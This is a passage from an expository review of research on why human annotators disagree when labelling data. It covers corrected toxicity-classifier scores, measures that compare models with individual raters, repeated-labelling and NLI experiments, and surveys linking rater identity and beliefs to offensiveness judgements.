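Because the oracle follows the majority, its corrected recall of .494 means that slightly more than half of all "toxic" opinions were about comments that most people found acceptable. Using the repeat answers to remove slips recovered only about an eighth of the oracle's fall in ROC AUC and a seventh of its fall in recall.

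The researchers also trained a real toxicity classifier, using the most popular design from a public competition on the Jigsaw data.

| Metric | Against gold labels | Against corrected individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | .973 | .726 |
| Precision | .527 | .514 |
| Recall | .827 | .499 |

Precision barely changed because two effects nearly cancelled out. Some annotators disagreed with flags that were correct under the gold labels, but others agreed with flags that were false alarms under those labels. Recall fell because the classifier's misses now included "toxic" labels that a minority of annotators gave to comments most people accepted.

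The paper's best-known comparison, .95 against .73, is between two different systems. The best published model scored .95 against gold labels, and .73 is the majority oracle's corrected score. The table above shows a drop of about the same size for a single model. That model's classifier was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, so its scores reflect the technology of 2021. The oracle's scores depend only on the labels and would be the same today.

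The contrast between social and traditional tasks is based on five datasets, some of them small. The credibility task had 50 articles and 26 raters, and the word-meaning task had 177 sentences. Three of the five datasets had no repeat answers, so their corrected scores depend entirely on matrix factorisation. On PG13+, where both methods could be used, the average slip rate was .226 when estimated by matrix factorisation and .054 when estimated from repeat answers.

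The raw labels also cast doubt on the matrix-factorisation estimates. If 10% of all labels are slips, at least 10% should differ from the majority label. In the word-meaning task, the estimated slip rate was 10%, but only 1.3% of labels differed from the majority. The estimates for PG13+ and CIFAR-10H were also higher than the total disagreement, though by less than two percentage points. These average rates can be right only if they give small groups of contested items as much weight as large groups of clear ones.

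This hardly matters for the traditional tasks, since their raw scores are already high. It matters most for the credibility score, because the correction added 13.5 points. But the uncorrected score of 49.1% would strengthen the paper's main point that gold labels can hide a great deal of disagreement.

### Checking the correction against repeated answers

The Jigsaw data allowed a direct test of the deconvolution because, in 2,662 cases covering 577 comments, one annotator had judged the same comment at least three times. Gordon and colleagues took each person's most frequent answer for a comment as the primary label and built an ideal test set from these labels. At a slip rate of one in ten, the most common of three answers would be a slip only about 3% of the time. The researchers then kept one randomly chosen answer per person for each comment, as in an ordinary dataset, and applied the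 deconvolution to those answers alone.

The correction brought the oracle's accuracy 27.4% closer to its value on the ideal test set, and its ROC AUC 35.5% closer. The label distribution also moved closer to the ideal, as its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) fell from 0.66 to 0.38. The estimated slip rates were 0.112 from repeats and 0.136 from matrix factorisation, compared with 0.101 in the ideal set.

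The correction therefore moved the scores in the right direction but closed only about a quarter to a third of the gap. The test covered only one dataset and one two-way question, so it cannot show that the method works as well for the three-way credibility task, which had no repeats to check against.

### Where the assumptions can fail

With two categories, the method assumes that people who find a comment toxic mistakenly give the opposite label as often as people who don't. Suppose 40% of people find a comment toxic and always say so, while the other 60% don't but are less certain, and say "toxic" one time in three. Then 60% of the votes will be "toxic", and people will change their answers about 27% of the time. The method would estimate f at 0.16 and the share of people who find the comment toxic at 65%, which is further from the true 40% than the uncorrected 60%.

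Gordon and colleagues accept that the correction may not reduce noise when slip rates vary. They argue that overcorrecting would take an unusual number of independent slips on one item, which becomes exponentially less likely as the number of annotators grows. That argument covers items that get unusually many slips by chance, but not the example above, where the number of slips is what one should expect and a thousand annotators would produce the same 60%.

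With more than two categories, the method also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. In the credibility task, the options were "credible", "not sure" and "not credible", and someone who finds an article credible is surely more likely to choose "not sure" by mistake than "not credible". According to the paper, researchers could drop this assumption by collecting more repeats, in proportion to the number of categories.

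Pooling the repeats introduces a further error. If half the annotators never slip and the other half slip 30% of the time, the average slip rate is 15%, but the pooled self-disagreement rate of 21% gives an f of only 12%. The correction would then remove only some of the noise.

A primary label can also make opinions look firmer than they are. Somebody who would call a comment toxic 51% of the time gets the same label as somebody who always would. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a fact-checker who changes their answer on rereading an article because a different part caught their attention. This person might accept either verdict, yet the method gives a classifier full credit for one and none for the other. The researchers admit that this can make the score less realistic, and suggest that a future version could weight each decision by how much it matters to the annotator.

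Such weights would also let the score count some objections as worse than others, which the 2021 method does not do.

### Annotators, users and upper limits

The corrected scores describe the people who labelled the data, who may differ from the system's users. Gordon and colleagues note that this mismatch could distort a corrected score more than an ordinary one, because the ordinary score uses merged labels, which can hide some of the differences between the two groups. They also note that giving each annotator an equal vote puts minorities at a disadvantage. If a tenth of the annotators object to every decision and the rest approve of every one, accuracy is still 90%. A developer trying to raise the score would do best to please the largest group.

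The authors reply that gold labels have the same bias and also hide it, since the classifier in this example would score 100% against those labels. They propose giving more weight to under-represented groups and asking the affected communities how to set the weights, neither of which the 2021 method does.

The oracle's scores are not upper limits for recall or ROC AUC, although the paper treats them as such. This weakens its advice to compare tasks by dividing a classifier's corrected score by the oracle's. For the trained toxicity model, this ratio is 0.99 for ROC AUC, 0.66 for precision and 1.01 for recall. The recall ratio could not exceed 1 if the oracle set the maximum. The ROC AUC ratio doesn't show that the classifier had almost no room to improve, because ranking comments by their share of "toxic" votes could score higher than the oracle.

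Even for accuracy, the limit applies only to the instructions the annotators were given. Gordon and colleagues believe much of the disagreement in social tasks is irreducible. They cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement. Röttger and colleagues' short definition didn't help either, but their detailed guidelines improved agreement. A company can therefore raise the limit by writing a more detailed rule, although people who dislike the rule will still object to the decisions based on it.

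Choices in the analysis also affect the scores. The paper gives the oracle's recall on the Jigsaw data as .477 to .496, a range that reflects chance variation in the repeat answers. Switching to matrix factorisation raises the figure to .623, far outside that range. The paper warns that poor settings can inflate the results considerably, and advises competition organisers to decide on the settings in advance.

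They also recommend using the oracle in pilot studies, which is easier to defend. A thousand items may be too few to train a good classifier but are enough to estimate how well the oracle would do. If annotators often disagree even with the oracle, the team can change the question or the product before paying for a full dataset.

### Low scores that disagreement does not explain

Later work has found that disagreement seems to limit scores on some tasks but not on others. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, studied arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. In one tweet, the writer turns down a COVID vaccine because they hope to have babies one day, and the reader has to supply the claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Five annotators judged each of 1,482 tweets about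 vaccination or immigration.

F1 levelled off at around 0.67 for every language model the researchers adapted to the task. More data, extra features and training on soft labels did not raise it, so they also compared predictions with the full spread of votes. A model that predicted how the five votes would divide captured the disagreement better, but its F1 was the same.

We would expect this plateau if disagreement between annotators limited the score. However, the models reliably recognised tweets without an unstated argument but rarely gave a confident answer on tweets that contained one, so better models might still raise the score.

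*HumanVQA* (2026) used Cohen's kappa to compare which questions about images people and AI models answered correctly. When people could take their time, each participant agreed with the others at a kappa of 0.63 in one condition and 0.51 in another. The best models reached only about 0.4 with the human consensus. Since people agreed with one another more than that, human disagreement can't explain the models' shortfall. When people saw the images only briefly, however, agreement among them fell to 0.37 and 0.39, so whether the models fell short of human agreement depended on how long people had to look.

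### Comparing a system with the average expert

Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, turned this kind of comparison into a general measure, which compares a model's disagreement with individual annotators with the annotators' disagreement with one another. They worked with medical images, on which experts often disagree.

On the three comments from the first example, the classifier disagrees with 20% of the individual judgements, while two annotators drawn at random disagree 28% of the time. The ratio is about 0.71, so the classifier agrees with the annotators more often than they agree with each other. Lovchinsky and colleagues showed that, for two-way labels, the calculation needs only summary statistics. A comment's vote totals determine how many pairs of annotators disagree, so there is no need to know how each person voted.

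*Learn2Agree* (2021) gives a related formula based on agreement, in which a higher value is better:

Δ = average of S(κ between the model and each annotator) / average of S(κ between each pair of annotators)

The sigmoid function S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) keeps the ratio positive even when a kappa is negative. A ratio above 1 means the model does better than the average annotator. The function also compresses differences between kappas, so if annotators agree with each other at a kappa of 0.4 and the model agrees with them at 0.6, the ratio is only about 1.08.

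Lovchinsky and colleagues report that their models outperformed the average human on two medical-imaging tasks, and even the best experts in their data. This shows that the models agreed with the experts unusually well, but not that they made better diagnoses. A system that always gives the majority answer agrees with individual experts at least as often as they agree with each other. If most experts miss the same early sign of disease, a model that also misses it gets a better ratio than the one doctor who spots it.

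Contested items also make weak and strong systems look alike. If experts split evenly on every scan, a coin toss would agree with them as often as they agree with each other, so its ratio would be 1, the same as the average expert's. Having many such scans in a test set moves every system's ratio closer to 1.

### How many raters a classifier is worth

A manager deciding whether to replace human moderators may care less about a ratio than about how many people the classifier could stand in for. *Survey Equivalence* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, proposed a way to calculate this number.

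Suppose each comment has ten labels. The researchers choose k of the ten annotators at random, combine their votes into a prediction, and score it against the remaining annotators one at a time. Averaging over many random choices gives the expected score of a panel of k people. They repeat this for every k from 0 (a prediction that uses no votes) to 9 and call the results a power curve. They also score the classifier against one annotator at a time. The classifier's survey equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that scores at least as well, and it can be a fraction. A value of 4.77 corresponds to asking five people about 77% of the comments and four people about the rest.

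For the three example comments, the classifier agrees with 80% of individual judgements. A majority vote of nine annotators also agrees with the tenth 80% of the time, and smaller panels do worse. The classifier therefore matches a panel of nine, the largest that can be tested with ten labels per comment. It still disagrees with six of the thirty judgements, but a large panel would disagree with the same six.

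Resnick and colleagues see this as a difference in purpose between their measure, survey equivalence, and Gordon and colleagues'. Measuring agreement with individual people can help a company decide whether to use a classifier at all. If no process reaches, say, 80% agreement, the company might give up on moderation and redesign the product, as many newspapers did when they closed their comment sections. Survey equivalence helps with the narrower question of whether the classifier is a good substitute for human raters.

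The result depends heavily on how the panel's votes are combined into a prediction, because a poor method underrates the panel and makes the classifier look better by comparison. The Anonymous Bayesian Combiner was developed to address this, and it learns from the other items in the dataset. If two "toxic" votes and one "not toxic" vote were followed by another "toxic" vote 90% of the time on those items, it predicts "toxic" with a probability of 90%. It is paired with cross-entropy, a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the held-out person's answer, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. As the number of items grows, the panel's score approaches the best that any method of combining anonymous votes could achieve on this measure.

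In a simulated survey where people chose between pictures of cats and dogs, one soft classifier, which gives percentages, was equivalent to 1.96 raters by this method. It was equivalent to 6.32 raters when the panel's prediction was the share of votes for each animal. A version that gave only yes/no answers was equivalent to 4.31 raters when compared with majority votes, with an error range from 2.88 to 4.81.

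Part of this uncertainty comes from majority voting. The researchers settle ties at random, so a fourth voter adds nothing to a panel of three, and the power curve is flat between three and four. The probabilities used in the simulation imply a long-run score of 74.0% for the yes/no classifier and 74.2% for a panel of three, so the classifier's true value is just under three raters. A small chance error in its score can move the estimate past the flat stretch and add more than one rater.

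The three case studies with real data gave very different values. Resnick and colleagues tested a classifier of personal attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia comments, from a dataset with 10 to 20 raters per comment. The classifier was worth 4.24 raters before calibration and 7.63 after calibration, which adjusts the predicted percentages to match how often people see an attack. The error range was wide because the power curve is nearly flat at that point.

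The classifier's developers had found that its performance fell between that of groups of three raters and groups of five. They had scored it against the majority vote of ten people, using a sample in which half the comments came from users blocked for personal attacks. Resnick and colleagues scored it against one person at a time, using a random sample.

A classifier of news credibility had precision and recall of 50% to 75%, but it was equivalent to only 0.48 raters. It sorted 1,377 news events into four groups by the share of people it predicted would call them "certainly accurate". In the group where it predicted more than 90%, the true share was 83.1%, and where it predicted less than 60%, the true share was 77.7%. The overall share was 79.7%, so the classifier's output hardly helped to predict how anyone would label an event.

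The third case used Reddit votes to predict which of two images people would prefer. Most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes, but their vote totals were only as informative as 2.39 raters, so asking three people would have been better.

Survey equivalence doesn't require repeat answers, but it also doesn't separate raters' mistakes from real differences of opinion. Resnick and colleagues intend the value to rise when raters disagree more, since the task is then harder for people. This makes sense if the items are harder, but careless raters also raise the value. Suppose every comment has a correct label and a classifier finds it 95% of the time. If raters make independent mistakes 10% of the time, the majority vote of three people is right 97% of the time and beats the classifier. If they make mistakes 30% of the time, it takes about fifteen people to match it. A company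 that hired worse raters could therefore report a much higher value for the same classifier.

A classifier can also do well on average but poorly for particular groups. The later version of the paper recommends calculating the value separately for each group of raters, because a classifier might be worth several raters from one political camp and fewer than one from another. In 2021, Resnick and colleagues wrote that a classifier was ready for production once its value exceeded the number of raters who would otherwise do the job, but the later version says fairness or accountability may be a reason to keep people even when the classifier scores higher. It also warns that people may change what they write once a classifier is in place, so its score on old comments may not hold for new ones.

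## Experiments on why annotators disagree

Experimenters can design studies to test whether annotators disagree because of slips or differences of opinion, rather than relying on whatever repeat answers an old dataset contains. They can ask a hundred people instead of five, question the same people again months later, have them explain their answers, or change the instructions and see whether the disagreement goes away.

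Much of this work uses natural language inference (NLI), a common test of language understanding. An annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). Few people have strong feelings about the answers, so any lasting disagreement must come largely from how people read the sentences.

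### More people per item

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowd workers. The workers used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 answers each.

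If everyone is estimating the same true position with some error, the answers to a pair should form a single bell curve, wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. If people read the pair in two different ways, the answers should form two humps. The researchers set aside ten answers per pair, fitted a single curve to the rest, then fitted a mixture of as many curves as the data seemed to need, and checked which predicted the ten answers better. A second hump that arose by chance would make the predictions worse.

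One curve was enough for most pairs. About 20% had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the new answers better. In one such pair, people disagreed over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

A second group of readers would therefore probably reappear in a new sample of similar workers. One group may still be wrong, since a quarter of the workers might misread a phrase in the same way. The test can also miss real differences of opinion, because views that vary gradually form a single wide hump.

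Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the usual labels but collected 100 per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 4,645 items. About two thirds come from SNLI and MNLI, two widely used NLI datasets, from which the researchers picked items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The rest come from αNLI, where people choose the likelier of two explanations for how a short story ended. To keep out careless workers, the researchers set an entry test of five easy items, which about 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI work failed. They also mixed other easy items into the real work.

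Collecting more labels resolved some of the original disagreements but not others. Three of the five original annotators had said that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said this doesn't follow. When asked whether someone gliding under a huge parachute was "falling to safety", the new annotators split 50–50. Both items had started with a three-to-two vote, so five labels were too few to show which disagreement would persist.

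The new majority differed from the old label on 25% of the chosen SNLI items and 32% of the chosen MNLI items. These rates are high because the researchers chose items on which annotators had already disagreed. The changed labels make up only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets from which the researchers drew the items. On αNLI, where they used every item and each old label came from one person, the new majority differed from the old label on 10.6% of items.

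Nie and colleagues then recruited a separate group of annotators to give 100 more labels to each of 200 items from each source. They compared the two groups' soft labels using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| Source of items | Distance between the two groups | Distance from an even split | Items with the same majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 0.04 | 0.32 | 97% |
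| SNLI | 0.06 | 0.38 | 94% |
| MNLI | 0.07 | 0.30 | 86% |

The share of votes for each label stayed almost the same. The majority label was less stable. On MNLI it changed for one item in seven even with 100 votes in each set, presumably because a few votes can tip a nearly even split. A soft label from many people is therefore easier to reproduce than a gold label on contested items.

Agreement among a few annotators can also mislead. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected new labels for 12 items on which the original MNLI annotators had all agreed, and found that the new labels varied too. Their annotators also explained their choices in writing, which showed that people often disagreed because they were judging different parts of the sentence.

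### Asking annotators to stand by their labels

The votes of a large crowd can measure precisely how opinion splits on an item, but they don't show which labels were mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead used four annotators to build *VariErr NLI*, the dataset that Chew and colleagues later re-analysed. The annotators could choose more than one label for an item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each choice. For 500 items from the contested MNLI part of ChaosNLI, they gave 1,933 reasons for 878 distinct pairs of item and label.

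At least a month later, all four annotators reviewed the anonymous reasons, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

In one item, the first sentence said that the Jesuits had made little effort to convert people in Asia, and the second said that their presence had helped to convert them. An annotator marked this as entailment and gave the reason "the speaker does not understand". The reason has nothing to do with either sentence, and all four annotators later rejected it, including the one who wrote it.

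By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. The paper also gives a figure of 37.6% of items, but this seems to count every item with at least one reason rejected by the annotator who wrote it, even if another annotator's reason kept the label from counting as an error.

Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Mistakes therefore explain at most about a third of the labels beyond the first. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, which is still low. The researchers had chosen contested items, so the share of errors could be quite different in an ordinary dataset.

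The rule can also misclassify labels. For one item, annotators judged whether newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5, given that the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason, so the rule counts the label as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted it. The first annotator may have noticed a mistake or been persuaded by someone else's reason. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a comparison group who reviewed their own labels without seeing anyone else's.

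Chew and colleagues found another sign that much of the disagreement was sincere. Annotators mostly stood by their labels on ambiguous items, where they differed from one another, and the odds that they would later reject their own label were about a third lower on these items than on others. There were only four annotators, so one or two stubborn people could have a large effect on this result.

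### Discussion and adjudication

The second round of VariErr resembles adjudication, in which annotators discuss their reasons until they settle on one label, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept the exchange anonymous to limit group pressure and did not require anyone to agree. When they removed every reason that fewer than two of the three other annotators accepted, alpha rose further, to 0.69. Much of that increase comes from the filtering itself, because deleting unpopular answers makes the remaining ones look more alike.

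Colleagues also rejected reasons that their writers still defended. Of 153 rejected reasons for "neutral", 92 were rejected only by colleagues. A procedure that required a single answer would have recorded these 92 as corrected mistakes, though their writers had not changed their minds.

The same problem would arise if a panel of radiologists discussed a scan and agreed on a diagnosis. One doctor might have pointed out a shadow that the others had missed, or the others might have given way to a senior colleague. The final label would be the same either way, so to tell which happened, researchers would need each doctor's diagnosis from before and after the discussion, and preferably an outside check such as a biopsy.

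### Asking the same people again

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes repeat labelling as the standard but slow and expensive way to measure a person's consistency.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale for form, for meaning and overall, and after a substantial delay they rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, roughly the change that would result if one rating in four moved by a single point. But different people's ratings for meaning had a correlation of only 0.445. This suggests that each person had a fairly steady standard and that the standards differed. However, the changes would also be small if most ratings fell within a narrow part of the scale.

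An annotator's judgements can change more when the gap between sessions is longer. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. Months later, the same expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in all three myths.

| Task | What people repeated | Result |
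|---|---|---|
| Four language tasks (the study that Xu and Jurgens cite) | Labels | About 25% changed |
| Toxic comments that divided people almost evenly (Gordon and colleagues) | Labels | 29.1% changed |
| Contested NLI items (Weber-Genzel and colleagues) | Judging their own earlier reasons | They did not accept 11.4% |
| Pairs of AI answers (*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*) | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Average change of 0.21 to 0.33 points |
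| Sumerian myths (Shvets) | Segments and their labels | Similar segments, different labels |

The tasks can't be ranked by difficulty because the measures differ too much. People can recognise their own argument as sensible more easily than they can arrive at the same label from scratch, so the 11.4% is probably lower than the share of labels that would have changed if annotators had labelled the items again from scratch.

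In the Sumerian study, the expert's two readings went through much the same sequence of roles but started it one step apart, so a single shift in interpretation changed many labels together. Gordon and colleagues' correction treats slips as independent, which they were not here. The study had one reader and three myths, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

Timing may also affect agreement between annotators. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The gaps were not assigned at random. Annotators spread their work over more days in later batches, when they were under academic pressure, so fatigue or changing standards could explain the drop. Annotators who labelled the same tweet within a minute may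 also have been working side by side.

Repeats would not expose an annotator who consistently skips work. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) describes three research assistants labelling emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One labelled only 184 sentences and left the rest blank, even though "no emotion" was an option. Most of this person's apparent disagreement with the others came from the missing labels. Their agreement was an F1 of about 0.08 when blanks were counted as "no emotion", but 0.38 to 0.40 on the 184 labelled sentences, not far below the 0.49 between the other two assistants.

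The other two assistants still chose the same main emotion only 42% of the time, partly because of the list of emotions. For one sentence, one assistant chose anticipation and fear, while the other left the main slot empty and wrote in "pessimism". These answers are close in meaning, but they count as different in the score.

### Changing what annotators see

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when given more context. They were testing whether people disagree because they fill in missing details differently, in which case more context should reduce disagreement. Raters compared two words on their own, then within a sentence, and then with a whole paragraph as background, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For instance, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular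 canal, one group decided that picnicking was ruled out, and a smaller group stayed neutral.

Longer texts are also more tiring, and tiredness alone could increase the variance. The researchers therefore measured how much a second hump improved the predictions, since random errors from tiredness should not create two groups. The improvement was 0.11 for single words, 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs. Moving from words to sentences seems to have created real differences in how people interpreted the text, while moving to paragraphs added no clear further split. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the evidence preliminary. It also concerns general background, and a moderator might find it much more useful to see the tweet that an insult replies to.

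*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, November 2026) replaced the first sentence of SNLI items with a photograph. This was possible because each of those sentences was originally the caption of a photograph. The researchers chose 225 items originally labelled "neutral". Five people judged each item with the caption and later judged it again with the photograph, giving a label, a reason and a confidence score each time.

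| What happened when the photograph replaced the caption | Items |
|---|---|
| Disagreement fell | 63 |
| Disagreement rose | 85 |
| The amount of disagreement stayed the same, but the mix of labels changed | 22 |
| All five people switched together to a different label | 27 |
| The mix of labels stayed the same | 28 |

Average disagreement rose slightly, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. A photograph can resolve ambiguities in a caption, but it can also add details that people interpret differently.

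The study never had people judge the same caption twice as a comparison, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. If each person had a one in four chance of changing their label on a second look, at least one of the five would do so on 76% of items. But the photographs clearly mattered, because annotators changed their labels about half the time. The researchers had picked the items so that earlier labels for the photographs were split evenly between the three answers, which made many changes likely.

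People were still fairly confident when they disagreed. In the caption task, their average confidence on a six-point scale was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. Guessing therefore probably does not explain most of the splits, though confident people can still be mistaken. Riedler and colleagues also compared people's reasons on the 170 items where disagreement had changed. In 157 of 850 cases, someone kept the same label for a different reason, which even a full set of individual labels would not show.

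### Would clearer guidelines solve it?

In a randomised hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement between annotators. This is the best support for the view that annotators disagree mainly because they lack clear instructions.

But the people with the guidelines were asked only whether a post met someone else's criteria. Their personal views may have varied as much as those of the group asked for their own opinions.

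Röttger and colleagues call the two approaches "prescriptive" and "descriptive". In prescriptive annotation, annotators all apply one written belief, so a disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own beliefs, so a disagreement may be what the researcher wants to record. An advantage of the prescriptive approach is that outsiders can read the rule and object to it. But somebody still has to decide whose belief becomes the rule, and minority views can get lost at that stage.

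How much a rule can help annotators agree depends on the question. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) used human labels for 300 videos that TikTok had removed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for whether a video was political, 0.48 for whether it was intolerant and 0.38 for whether it encouraged thoughtful reflection. General carelessness doesn't explain the gap well, because it should have lowered agreement about politics too. A better definition of "intolerant" might narrow the gap, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

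*A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav, 2022) examines individual disagreements between annotators who looked for elements of a plot in news sentences, such as a complication or its resolution. One sentence mentioned "the DNC hack" without describing it, and the annotators disagreed about whether a mention counts as a complication. A rule about such mentions could settle this. Another sentence described a company's rebranding, which one annotator took as resolving a problem and another did not. Levi and colleagues doubt that a general rule could settle this second disagreement, because it depends on how each person understands one word in one context.

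Much of the disagreement was about whether a sentence had a plot. Average kappa for the individual elements was 0.71 over all sentences, and 0.83 over those where the annotators agreed on whether there was a plot. Part of this increase is automatic, because when only one annotator finds a plot in a sentence, the annotators also disagree about its elements.

Experience with a task can create agreement that newcomers do not share. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators unanimously agreed on whether a text was stigmatising for 62% of items. In the next round, which included a new annotator, unanimous agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30% and 25%. The returning pair may have learned to apply the definition properly, or they may have grown used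 to each other's narrow reading of it.

Even long guidelines leave gaps. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts may disagree even when they apply criminal law. Still, clear guidelines can remove most disagreement about how to apply some policies, as they did in the hate-speech experiment.

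### Who took part

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski hired crowd workers with approval ratings of at least 98% and removed 14 whose answers matched other people's poorly. Nie and colleagues blocked people who failed items on which almost everyone else had agreed. VariErr relied on master's students in computational linguistics and one of the paper's authors. Riedler and colleagues had 21 annotators, most of them not native English speakers. Three of the annotators were also authors, but the main findings held when their answers were left out.

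Checks that keep out careless annotators can also exclude people who read carefully and reach unusual conclusions. The remaining annotators may then agree with each other more than the public would.

The annotators' sincerity is also little evidence of how common their opinions are. If four students still defend their labels after a month, their disagreement is probably real, but the people whose comments a platform removes might split differently or all side with the minority. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators from the population of interest. They cite one study with 641 annotators but only 15 examples. Another chose annotators with a connection to the problem by asking women journalists to label harassment aimed at them.

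## Surveys of who disagrees with whom

Researchers test whether opinions differ between groups by recruiting many raters of different ages, ethnic backgrounds and political views. They record these details for each rater, have the raters judge the same kind of material, and compare the groups' answers. If the groups differ, a gold label depends partly on whom the dataset's builders hired.

### How a majority vote can erase a group

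Suppose 80% of a pool of raters belong to group A and 20% to group B, and a comment offends everyone in B and a quarter of A. The offended raters in each group make up 20% of the pool, so 40% of raters vote "offensive" and the comment's gold label is "harmless". Even with B unanimous, more than 37.5% of A would have to be offended for the label to change.

A classifier that leaves the comment up matches the gold label and agrees with 60% of the pool, but that includes 75% of group A and nobody in group B. The soft label would not show this split, because the share of offended raters would also be 40% if the comment offended 40% of each group. To tell these cases apart, developers need each rater's label and group.

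Hiring more people from the same pool would not help, because larger panels follow the pool's majority even more closely.

### Which groups flag more comments

The largest survey of this kind is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). It recruited 17,280 US residents through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The sample gave extra weight to the kinds of comment that had divided people in a pilot. Participants rated comments in batches of 20, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and said whether they would want to see each comment and whether it should be allowed online. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating only 15% of the time.

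The researchers then modelled how often each person flagged a comment, meaning they rated it "moderately toxic" or worse, and estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of flagging a comment divided by the chance of not flagging it. The last column below converts each ratio into the number of comments in 100 that a person with that trait would flag if the comparison person flagged 20.

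| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Comments flagged per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 32 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 27 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 24 |
| Ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 22 |
| Has seen toxic content online | Has not | 0.78 | 16 |

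Neither gender nor being conservative rather than liberal made a significant difference. The statistical model allows people with the same traits to differ by more than chance, so a few very strict raters are less likely to make their whole group look strict.

These figures measure how strict people are overall, not which comments they object to. Two groups can flag the same number of comments but rarely flag the same ones, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found so little effect of politics.

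### Beliefs and identities

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 US crowd workers to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The workers also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, such as empathy and respect for tradition. The researchers averaged each worker's ratings for each type of post and compared these averages with the worker's beliefs and identity.

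Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37) and the swearing more offensive (0.17). In a survey that mixes many kinds of comment, opposite differences like these can cancel out.

| Belief or identity | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts as offensive | Correlation with rating them as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
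| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free speech, even if offensive | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

The raters' race mattered much less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and White participants 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Racist beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings (the square of the correlation), while the racial gap accounted for about 1% in this sample. Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

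The figure for racist beliefs partly measures the same opinion twice. The questionnaire covers denial of racial inequality, and some of the anti-Black posts played down racism, so people who agreed with those posts would tend to score highly on the questionnaire and see little wrong with the posts. Still, beliefs may be more informative than identity in other settings too. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did.

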